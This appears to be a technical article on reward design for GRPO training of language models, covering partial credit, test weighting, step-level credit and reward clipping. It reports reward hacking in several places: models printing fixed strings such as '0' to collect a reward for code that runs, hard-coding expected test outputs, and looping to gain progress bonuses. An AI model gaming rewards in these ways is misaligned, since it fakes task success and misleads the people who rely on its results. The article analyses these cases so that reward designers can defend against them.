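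This problem can occur even when rewards vary widely at the start. In the first row of the table, the initial reward variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 after the cut, yet the policy learns faster after the cut. With the true rewards, the variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer. This matters for methods that choose questions by the predicted spread of their rewards, like the selector of Mahrooghi and colleagues, because with a graded reward, a large spread can come from a mediocre answer that the policy is about to settle on.

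### When the mediocre answer leads to the best one

A real model computes every answer's score from the same parameters, so the scores are not independent. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each answer a list of features. If two answers have similar features, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. The growth rate of the best answer's score then has a second term, the product of the mediocre answer's probability, its advantage, and its similarity to the best answer.

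In the first row of the table, with a similarity of 0.5, the best answer's score grows at a rate of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25 instead of 0.05, and its probability rises from the start. With a similarity of −0.5, its score falls at a rate of 0.15. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer with negative similarity delays learning further and can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer. If the two answers are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre one may even be necessary for the policy to reach the best one.

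For the eight programs, this means that a program with the right algorithm but a small bug is a good candidate for partial credit, because most of its tokens are ones that a correct program needs. A brute-force program that is too slow for four of the ten tests passes the same number of tests and gets the same reward of 0.6, but reinforcing it may make the fast algorithm less likely.

How common each kind of answer is also matters. Adding up the advantages of similar rollouts in a group estimates their probability times their advantage, up to a common factor. In the original group, the correct program has an advantage of +1.50, more than the combined +0.91 of the two six-test programs, even if those two use the same approach. Suppose instead that one program passes all ten tests, five use the same wrong approach and pass eight, and two pass none. The correct program then gets +1.02, while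 the wrong approach gets +2.39 in total. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the correct program would get +2.65 and the wrong approach would get a negative total.

### An experiment with pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with constraints from IFBench, a benchmark for following instructions. They added the same two constraints to 4,000 prompts, one of which was that the response must start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They trained for 1,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and 96 responses per prompt.

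When the model started much better at one constraint than at the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the pass-or-fail reward, it could learn both. When the model started at a similar level on both constraints, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

Once every response meets the easier constraint, the possible rewards are 0.5 and 1 under partial credit and 0 and 1 under pass-or-fail. GRPO's normalization removes this difference, so models with the same chance of meeting both constraints would learn equally fast under either scheme. The harm from partial credit therefore has to occur earlier, while the model is learning the easier constraint and responses that meet both become too rare to sample. This fits the theory, although the experiment did not isolate this step.

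With pass-or-fail rewards, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether fully correct responses turned up often enough, and it varied even with a fixed random seed because GPU computations are not perfectly repeatable. These runs also used large groups, which are more likely to include a fully correct response. If 1 percent of responses meet both constraints, 38 percent of groups of 96 contain none that do, compared with 92 percent of groups of eight.

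Other pairs of constraints reversed the result. The model again started out much better at one constraint, but partial credit taught both quickly. Pass-or-fail sometimes did as well and sometimes failed, and the failures often occurred when the model started with almost no chance of meeting both constraints. The starting probabilities therefore help predict the outcome but do not determine it. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported those with representative behavior, so the experiment does not show how often each outcome occurs.

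They also cite a result from Yiyou Sun and colleagues on models that almost never succeed fully at the start of training. These models performed better when trained first with partial credit and then with pass-or-fail rewards than with pass-or-fail rewards throughout. Once full successes are common enough to learn from, the switch removes the reward for settling on a partial answer.

### Credit that requires no progress

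A model can earn some partial rewards without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a pass-or-fail reward, but in one experiment with Qwen 3 4B and Lua, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error and produced the wrong output.

The models learned to get the 0.2 partial reward, and the average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward during training. The models often called their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed string such as "0". When the researchers tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, the models were likely to write the expected outputs of those tests into the program.

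| Training reward | Solved, LiveCodeBench in Lua | Solved, held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| Extra 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| Extra 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The Codeforces column is stronger evidence than the LiveCodeBench column, where part of the gap could be chance. In the researchers' search for good training settings, two other pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58 percent on LiveCodeBench. The partial reward still allowed some learning, since the untrained model scored 11 percent on that benchmark.

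A reward of 0.2 looks small next to 1, but a simple calculation shows why it can win. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $e$. Its average reward is

$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - e)$$

A program that prints "0" never crashes, so it always gets 0.2. An honest attempt has a higher average reward only if $p > e/4$, where $p$ is the probability that it is correct and $e$ is the probability that it crashes. If 40 percent of honest attempts crash, more than 10 percent must be correct for honest attempts to average more than 0.2. Crashes are common in a language the model hardly knows, which is also where designers are most tempted to reward code merely for running.

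Group normalization increases the effect of the small reward. If no program in a group passes, rewards of 0.2 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. With 16 running programs and 16 crashing ones, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. Even when some programs pass, a program that runs but gives wrong output still gets a positive advantage if 0.2 is above the group's mean reward. If half the group are such programs, this happens when fewer than 10 percent of the group pass.

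The fraction of tests passed is usually harder to exploit, but it has the same weakness when many tests share an expected output. If a problem's answers are all "yes" or "no", a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests and earn a higher reward than many real attempts to solve the problem will get at the start of training.

### Weighting tests by difficulty

Test suites often contain many easy tests and only a few hard ones. Before training, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on programming problems from the TACO collection. For 53 percent of the problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80 percent of the model's programs passed each one. The figure was 57 and 58 percent in two other collections. The easy tests then dominate the reward because there are so many of them, an effect Wang and colleagues call cardinality bias.

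The effect is easiest to see in the advantage of a single program. Let test $j$ have weight $w_j$, let $\rho_j$ be the share of programs in the group that pass it, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes it and 0 if not. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

A test that every program passes adds nothing to the learning signal, however large its weight. But a hundred easy tests that programs occasionally fail can outweigh real progress on a few hard tests.

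In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95 percent of programs, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20 percent. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.50 when the score is the fraction of tests passed. A still leads, by 13.5 to 10.9, when each hard test has about four and a half times the weight of an easy one.

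Their method, VeRPO (Verifiable Dense Reward Policy Optimization), also divides each weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, with $\alpha$ set to 2. $\hat{N}(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests whose pass rates are close to $\rho_j$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Together, the hundred easy tests now count about as much as one easy test would alone, and the ten hard tests about as much as one hard test. Program B gets 0.41 and program A gets 0.13.

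VeRPO adds a second advantage for passing the whole suite, discounted slightly for each attempt used. It subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The next table shows the percentage of programming competition problems from CodeElo that the model solved when given several attempts. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward solved 31.6 percent.

| Form of partial credit | Partial credit alone | With the reward for full success |
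|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 37.6 | 40.4 |

VeRPO scores 8.8 points higher than ordinary GRPO, and about 3 points higher when it runs without partial credit. Those 3 points come from its other changes, such as the discount for extra attempts and the different normalization, and partial credit accounts for the other 5.8. The plain fraction did worst on its own, and adding it to the reward for full success raised the score by only about one point. The comparison doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs, so differences that small may be chance. When the model had a single attempt in training and testing, VeRPO's average lead over GRPO across the benchmarks was 1.3 points.

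The weights depend on the current group, so the same program can get different rewards at different stages of training. This makes changes in the average partial reward hard to interpret, and the share of programs that pass the whole suite is a better measure of progress. The scheme also relies on the rarely passed tests being correct. A test with a wrong expected output has no effect if every program fails it, but if a few programs match that output by accident, the test gets a large weight and rewards them.

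### Squaring the fraction and ranking within classes

A simpler fix is to square the fraction of tests passed, as a method called RefineRL does. With ten tests, passing six gives a reward of 0.36 and passing nine gives 0.81. The first test passed adds only 0.01 and the last adds 0.19, so the reward rises most when a program passes its final test.

HERO, a method that combines a verifier with a reward model (a network trained to score answers), uses a stricter rule. The reward model ranks failed answers only against other failed answers, and passing answers only against other passing answers, so it cannot place a failed answer above one that passed. Because it ranks the passing answers too, a group in which every answer passes still gives a signal.

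The table applies both ideas to the eight programs. For the ranking, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.2 times the fraction of tests passed, which stands in for a reward model's score.

| Tests passed | Fraction | Squared fraction | Ranked within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.50 | +1.84 | +2.59 |
| 9 | +1.24 | +1.32 | −0.02 |
| 6 | +0.46 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| 0 | −1.11 | −0.90 | −0.59 |

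Squaring barely changes the probability of the six-test programs and still strongly reinforces the nine-test program. It reduces the reinforcement of a common near miss but doesn't eliminate it. In the group with one correct program and five that pass eight tests, the five together still get more reinforcement than the correct one (+1.77 versus +1.46). Squaring also doesn't stop the program that always prints "no" from being reinforced when every other program in its group does worse.

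Ranking within classes keeps full success the priority as long as a group contains a pass. In a group without one, all score differences come from the ranking, and GRPO enlarges small ones when it divides by the standard deviation. If the correct program in the table had passed no tests, the nine-test program's advantage would have risen from −0.02 to +1.79. To keep partial credit small in such groups, a designer has to limit it after normalization or leave out the division.

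### Choosing from the starting probabilities

The growth formula gives a rough limit on how large a partial reward can be. Suppose a full success earns 1 and has probability $f$ at the start, a common kind of partial success earns $r$ and has probability $m$, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is $V = f + mr$. Partial successes gain nothing if $r$ is below $f/(1-m)$. Full success grows faster than partial success if $f(1-V)$ is greater than $m(r-V)$, which works out to

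$$r \;<\; \frac{f\,(1 + m - f)}{m\,(1 - m + f)}$$

| Full success, f | Partial success, m | Partial success gains nothing below | Full success grows faster below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If full and partial success are equally likely, any partial reward below 1 passes the second test. This fits the results for constraint pairs that started at similar levels. If half of all answers are partial successes, a reward of 0.5 for them passes only when at least about 11 percent of all answers are full successes. The calculation treats each kind of answer as a single answer with its own score and covers only the first step of training. It can help spot risky settings, but it can be too pessimistic, since partial credit taught some constraint pairs that started at unequal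 levels.

To use it, a designer samples answers from the starting policy and counts full and partial successes for each type of prompt. Rare successes need a large sample, since a 1 percent chance of full success still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 300 answers. The choice then depends on the counts:

- If a group contains at least one full success on average, pass-or-fail already gives a signal in most groups, and partial credit adds a risk for little gain.
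- If full successes are rarer but still appear regularly across a batch, and one kind of partial success is much more common, pass-or-fail with larger groups is the safer first choice. A partial reward below the limit in the table is an alternative. The failed runs of Shang and colleagues are a reason to try pass-or-fail more than once before giving up on it.
- If the two are about equally likely, either reward should work, and partial credit reduces the number of silent groups.
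- If full successes almost never appear, pass-or-fail has nothing to reinforce. Partial credit is then worth using at first, with a switch to pass-or-fail once groups begin to contain full successes.

Partial credit should go to answers that a small change could make correct. Before training, the designer can use the reward function to score a few programs that don't attempt the problem, such as an empty one and one that always prints "0". If any of them earns more than the policy's average real attempt, the policy can raise its reward by writing programs like it instead of trying to solve the problem.

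## Rewarding intermediate steps

Partial credit changes the score of a finished answer, but GRPO still gives every token of that answer the same advantage. If a mathematics solution sets up the right equation but fails because of an error in its last line, training makes both the equation and the error less likely. In a solution that passes, training reinforces an unnecessary step as strongly as the key idea. The credit-assignment problem is deciding which parts of a rollout deserve credit or blame for its result.

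The shared advantage is right on average, since a step that makes success more likely is reinforced over many rollouts. But in any one rollout it also reflects everything that happened after the step, so it is a noisy signal for that step. A step-level reward is meant to remove this noise by crediting each step separately.

### Where step credit comes from

The most direct way to get rewards for steps is to have people read solutions and mark each step as right or wrong. Labeling every new rollout by hand is impractical, so developers use these labels to train a process reward model, a network that scores steps. Some process reward models learn only from whether whole answers passed. The policy can learn to exploit a process reward model's errors, as it can with other verifiers.

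Monte-Carlo estimates can assign credit to each step without labels or a second network. The trainer cuts an answer at some point, has the policy finish it several times from there, and uses the share of continuations that pass the verifier to estimate the chance of success from that point. A step's credit is the change in this chance from the start of the step to its end. A variant that uses less compute trains a critic to predict the chance of success from the text so far.

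### A failed answer in three steps

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. In one attempt, the first step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The second step contains an error and lowers it to 0.2. The third step ends in a wrong answer, so the chance falls to 0. The table compares three ways to credit the steps, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Same credit for every step | Outcome minus chance before | Change in chance |
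|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the last column rewards the good first step. Its entries add up to −0.5, the outcome minus the starting chance, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

Averaged over many continuations from the first step, the shared credit would give that step the same value. Four in five continuations would pass and give the step +0.5, and one in five would fail and give it −0.5, for an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. So accurate Monte-Carlo credit gives the same training signal on average as the final verdict, but with less noise. The simplest way to reduce noise is to sample more answers, so Monte-Carlo credit has to be judged against that.

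The estimates are also noisy. With four continuations at each point, the first step's estimated credit would be negative in 9 percent of cases and zero in 19 percent, even though its true value is +0.3.

### Bonuses that cancel along the path

A designer may also want to reward progress that is not a chance of success, such as the number of subtasks an agent has completed. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this is safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let $s_t$ be the situation after $t$ steps, and let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be any number the designer assigns to a situation. Each step earns the bonus

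$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every rollout, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect its starting situation, so the bonuses shift the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

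A plain progress bonus, which rewards every rise in potential but doesn't penalize falls, can give an agent more reward for looping than for finishing the task. An agent that moves from a potential of 0.5 to 0.8 and back gets 0.3 per loop. After four loops it has collected 1.2, more than a reward of 1 for finishing. In a written solution, the loop would be making a mistake and then correcting it. With the potential-based bonus and no discounting, the fall subtracts the 0.3 that the rise added, so each loop earns 0.

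The guarantee holds when training credits each step with all the reward that follows it. Without discounting, that sum is the final outcome minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline that depends on the text so far. This is the "outcome minus chance before" column in the example. Crediting a step only with its own bonus, as in the last column, is safe if the potential is the policy's true chance of success, but it can fail with a cruder potential. For example, if the potential counts completed subtasks, a step that looks up information needed for a subtask earns nothing.

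Potential-based bonuses affect GRPO only if different steps get different advantages. If a trainer instead adds the undiscounted bonuses to each rollout's final score, every rollout for the same prompt receives the same extra amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

### The price of Monte-Carlo credit

Step credit has to improve training enough to justify the compute it uses. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, using 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models. They compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens, counting continuations and discarded samples, and at equal training time. They wrote down the main comparisons before each study and used the same prompts and evaluation samples for all methods under each random seed.

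Their Monte-Carlo reward cuts each answer at five points and samples four continuations from each. If the cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from each adds 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 times the answer's length. Four from each add ten times the answer's length, so continuations make up 10/11, or 91 percent, of all tokens, which matches the share Singh and colleagues measured. With the same number of tokens, the Monte-Carlo version made 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO.

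After equal numbers of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Counting the cost reversed the result:

| Continuations per cut | Difference from GRPO at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the trainer generates and scores the continuations without training on them, and generating text in large batches is relatively fast. The comparisons at equal updates and equal time were not in the plans written in advance, but GRPO led the four-continuation reward at equal time in all twelve seeds. At equal tokens, that reward also trailed GRPO by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models.

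These time comparisons end early, when the Monte-Carlo run has used up its tokens. Another study, with longer answers, let the step-level methods train for as long as GRPO took to use the same token budget. With four continuations, the step-level method still trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one, it trailed by 1.1 points, a difference that could be chance. A variant modeled on VinePPO, which uses the changes in estimated success as the advantages and takes four optimizer steps per batch, also trailed by 1.1 points. Training on the continuations as well gave the worst result, 5.2 points behind GRPO, because it made each update so slow.

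A critic makes the continuations unnecessary. Singh and colleagues tested one that predicts success from the model's internal activations. With the same number of tokens, crediting each segment with the change in predicted success made little difference (−0.4 points), while subtracting the prediction from the final reward gained 0.7 points. Fitting the critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and with equal training time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO, respectively.

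These results cover a narrow setting. The models in the matched-compute studies had at most 4 billion parameters, and those trained with step-level rewards were all Qwen models. The problems were math questions with numeric answers. Most runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B limited answers to 380 tokens, which cut off 73 percent of the model's answers at the start of training, so it partly learned to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3. Answers were also split at fixed token positions instead of at the ends of reasoning steps. The original VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task, reportedly outperformed GRPO. Singh and colleagues adapted published methods to their own training setup and did not reproduce them exactly.

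### Why a well-aimed update can still fail

Because training runs are expensive, researchers may check a step-level reward by looking only at the direction of a single update. An update that only reweights whole answers is a weighted sum of the answers' gradients. Step credit can improve on the best such sum only through the part of its update that no weighting of whole answers can produce. Singh and colleagues compared this part with the matching part of a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient. The cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.84. It was about zero when they shuffled the step credits within each answer.

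In a separate study with its own training settings, they added the Monte-Carlo credit to the GRPO advantage with different weights and trained for 32 iterations. At weights of 1 or less, the result was within 3 points of GRPO's. At a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below GRPO's. In those runs, the cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it cannot show that a term has too much weight. The high-weight policy's KL divergence from the initial model was about 30 times that of the low-weight policies, and its choice of tokens had become much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with optimizing the step reward too hard.

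A second test also accounts for noise and cost. For an update $u$ and an estimated accuracy gradient $\hat{h}$, it computes

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat{h}\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

The numerator grows when updates point toward higher accuracy, and the denominator grows when they are noisy. The four-continuation reward scored 1.56 times as high as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as high per generated token. The per-token test ranked one, two and four continuations in the same order as training did. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict final accuracy, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five step-level rewards they checked. Those errors are about as large as the gains a designer would hope to detect, so the test cannot confirm a small benefit, though it can rule out a reward that uses far too many tokens.

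Noise from sampling the continuations contributed only 4 percent of the average squared size of the four-continuation update. Using more continuations per cut would therefore have helped little, even though the credits for individual steps were unreliable.

### Spending the compute on choosing prompts

Singh and colleagues also tried using a critic to choose which prompts to train on. For each batch, the critic predicts the policy's chance of success on 24 candidate prompts. The trainer keeps the six with predictions closest to one half and adds two at random. This takes little compute because scoring a prompt requires reading it but not generating an answer.

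This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B at equal tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points at equal training time. The gains appeared again with new seeds and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used for evaluation. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not produce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. Dynamic sampling, which generates answers first and then discards silent groups, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at equal tokens.

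Selection reduced the share of silent groups in every setting with the standard learning rate, which is the usual argument for such methods, but accuracy rose in only some of those settings. A better predictor of accuracy gains was whether the policy would fail more than half of the candidate prompts, in which case aiming for a success rate of one half means choosing easier prompts. This rule predicted the result correctly in five of six tests planned in advance, although four of those five predictions were that selection would not help. The most convincing tests changed the target from one half to one quarter on the two models that had benefited, and the gain disappeared.

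The benefit came mainly early in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, most of it had disappeared after twice the token budget, and ordinary GRPO with a doubled learning rate did just as well. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO came within half a point when its learning rate started at double the usual value and then declined. The larger gains that Mahrooghi and colleagues reported from selecting questions should also be compared with a retuned baseline.

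### Agents whose progress is mostly invisible

Credit assignment is harder for agents that use tools, because one verdict may cover dozens of actions. But the trainer can observe what each action did, which provides information that a mathematics answer lacks. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information helps on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In a typical task, the agent looks up a customer, an order and a replacement product, then records an exchange in a database. The verifier checks the final database.

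For each seed, Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of rollouts from Qwen3-14B and used it to train several copies of the model for a single policy update. One copy learned from a pass-or-fail reward. Others learned from a graded score based on how many database fields were right at the end, and differed in how they spread the advantage over the agent's turns. The table shows the average share of required database changes that each model made correctly on held-out tasks.

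| Training reward | Turns that receive credit | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.522 |
| Pass-or-fail | All | 0.484 |
| Graded | All | 0.563 |
| Graded, rounded to three levels | All | 0.560 |
| Graded | Turns that improved the database | 0.510 |
| Graded | Random turns (four seeds instead of five) | 0.513 |

The best result comes from giving the finished rollout a graded score and spreading it evenly over all turns, with no credit for individual steps. A score with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) keeps 96 percent of the graded score's lead over pass-or-fail. Concentrating the advantage on the turns that made visible progress lost 5.3 points compared with spreading it evenly, and concentrating it on random turns was about as bad.

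In 98 percent of rollouts, all the visible progress came in a single turn, the final write to the database. Success depended on a chain of five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups that change nothing in the database. The lookups therefore got no credit, even though the agent could not have recorded the exchange without them. A Monte-Carlo estimate could have credited them, because finding the right customer order raises the chance of success. Crediting each step only with its own change in a potential misses this when the potential is as crude as a count of correct fields.

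The pass-or-fail model scored below the untrained one in four of five seeds, but this is weak evidence that such rewards do harm. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated the same trained models again, individual scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. Evaluating all the models in the same batch for each seed cancels some of this noise, but the pass-or-fail model trailed the untrained one by only 0.038 on average. The gap between graded and pass-or-fail rewards was about twice as large, at 0.079, though its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.009 to 0.149. These results also come from a single update, so we can infer little from them about a full training run.

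The evidence on concentrating credit in a few turns is stronger. On a second benchmark, BFCL V3, Zhou and colleagues trained ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model, with 20 seeds and held the total credit per rollout fixed. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered task success by 4.8 points compared with dividing it among all turns, and putting it on about three turns lowered success by 1.7 points. Spreading it over every tool call removed the loss. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, crediting each turn with all the progress that came after it, instead of only its own, did about as well as spreading the credit evenly.

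In a simulation, concentrated credit performed better only when the verifier could individually check about 80 percent of the necessary steps. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the share of steps that can be checked this way is about 15 percent for τ²-bench and 40 percent for BFCL. The simulated task was small and artificial, so the 80 percent threshold should not serve as a cutoff for real agents.

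### Tracing credit from the verifier's own checks

A verifier often contains more information than its final score. In an online shopping task, it may check the product, the size, the color and the price separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT* (Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing), use these checks to assign credit:

1. An engineer writes an adapter that exposes the verifier's individual checks, and confirms that together they reproduce the original score, including on deliberately altered rollouts.
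2. The adapter links each check to the actions that changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made it final or broke a rule.
3. For a rollout with a positive advantage, a search finds a small set of checks whose removal would lower the score. For one with a negative advantage, it finds checks whose repair would raise the score.
4. The method divides the credit for these checks among the linked actions. If the evidence is unclear, it assigns none.

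The final advantage of action $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda\,\text{clip}(C_{i,t}, -c, c)$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary shared advantage, $C_{i,t}$ is the traced credit, $\lambda$ sets its weight and $c$ limits its size. Suppose an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the countertop, but puts it in the wrong place. Picking up the egg can still earn a positive correction, while the wrong placement earns a negative one.

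Li and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, and the rates for their method are averages over three seeds.

| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final outcome only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Traced credit on randomly chosen actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit for final actions only | 86.1% | 75.4% |
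| Direct reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Full method | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Rewarding the checks directly, without tracing, gives 11 of the 16 points gained on ALFWorld and 12 of the 17.5 on WebShop. Tracing adds the rest. Placing the rewards at random removes nearly all of the gain, which is good evidence that the method credits useful actions.

The method needs no extra rollouts and adds 12 to 17 percent to training time on these benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared methods after the same number of updates, so this one had more training time, but such a small difference is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The main drawback is the engineering, since each adapter takes 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. The method also requires a verifier that an engineer can break into parts. Potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but Li and colleagues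 do not claim this for the method.

### Progress scores from a language model

When a verifier has no separate checks, another model can estimate progress. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a score, then average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the most likely one. This produces fine distinctions and few ties. In a simulated robot task from the LIBERO benchmark, they scored progress from video frames and added the score to the reward at every step. Without the added score, the robot needed about 1.8 times as many steps in the environment to reach the same success rates, and its final success rate was 0.69 instead of 0.76.

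Their bonus is the progress score itself, not the change in it, so the intermediate terms do not cancel when summed over an episode. A robot that stays at a score of 0.9 for a hundred steps collects 90 times the bonus weight, and if finishing ends the episode, staying there may earn more reward than finishing. The higher final success rate suggests that this did not happen here, but it could with a larger weight or a longer time limit.

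On coding tasks, scores tended to rise during failed rollouts as well as successful ones, so a rising score does not prove progress either. The rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.77 in failed rollouts and 0.85 in successful ones. Scores in failed rollouts may still have stayed lower.

Kwok and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, but their grader scored whole answers, so the result is not evidence about crediting individual steps. Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy in about 10 percent fewer updates. That figure leaves out the compute used to run the grader, which could outweigh such a small saving. Counting updates makes more sense in robotics, where collecting experience is often the expensive part.

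### What could explain the conflicting results

| Study | Source of step information | Shared outcome signal | Compared at equal | Result of adding step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, four continuations | Extra sampling | Kept | Tokens; training time | −14.3; −7.8 points |
| Zhou and colleagues, τ²-bench | Changes in the database | Redistributed to a few turns | Rollouts, for one update | −5.3 points |
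| Li and colleagues, ALFWorld; WebShop | The verifier's own checks | Kept | Updates | +16.1; +17.5 points |
| Kwok and colleagues, LIBERO | A model's progress scores | Kept | Environment steps | About 1.8 times fewer steps |

The clearest difference between the mathematics and agent results is the amount of extra computation. Monte-Carlo credit multiplied the number of generated tokens by about eleven, while the traced credit of Li and colleagues came from logs the trainer already had. Even a modest reduction in noise can justify 15 percent more time.

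Task length probably matters too. ALFWorld allows up to 50 actions, many of them irrelevant to the outcome, so a shared advantage is noisier there than in a mathematics answer of a few hundred tokens. But Monte-Carlo credit also takes more compute on a longer task, because each continuation is longer.

The two tool-use studies seem to disagree about whether it matters which actions get credit, but they assigned credit differently. Zhou and colleagues found that crediting progress turns worked no better than crediting random ones, while Li and colleagues lost almost their entire gain when they credited random actions. Zhou and colleagues moved the whole advantage onto a few turns, which left the other necessary steps with nothing. Li and colleagues kept the shared advantage on every action and added a limited correction, and their links also cover actions that reveal information. Even their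 version that credits only final actions beat GRPO by 8.5 points on ALFWorld. This suggests that the harm comes from taking credit away from the rest of the chain, not from giving extra credit to its end. The studies also differ in models, tasks and length of training, and neither varied these conditions one at a time.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the same amount of step credit to randomly chosen steps. If this works as well as the intended placement, the step scores are not identifying useful steps, and any gain has another cause, such as a larger effective learning rate. If the intended placement works better, the designer still has to compare it with ordinary GRPO trained for the same time with a well-chosen learning rate.

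## Clipping and squashing large rewards

Some verifiers return a score with no upper limit, such as how many times faster a program runs than a reference version. One extreme score can then dominate an update. Suppose two of eight programs are wrong and score 0, and the six correct ones score 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 100. After GRPO's normalization, the program that scored 100 has an advantage of +2.64. The program that tripled the speed gets −0.32, not far from the −0.42 of the wrong ones. If the 100 came from a timing error, training reinforces a program because of that error and discourages one that really is three times as fast.

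Open-ended scores also make it hard to train on several tasks at once, because a learning rate that suits scores near 1 can be far too large for scores near 1,000. Reward clipping solves both problems by cutting scores off at fixed limits, but it gives all scores beyond the same limit the same value.

### What clipping did in Atari games

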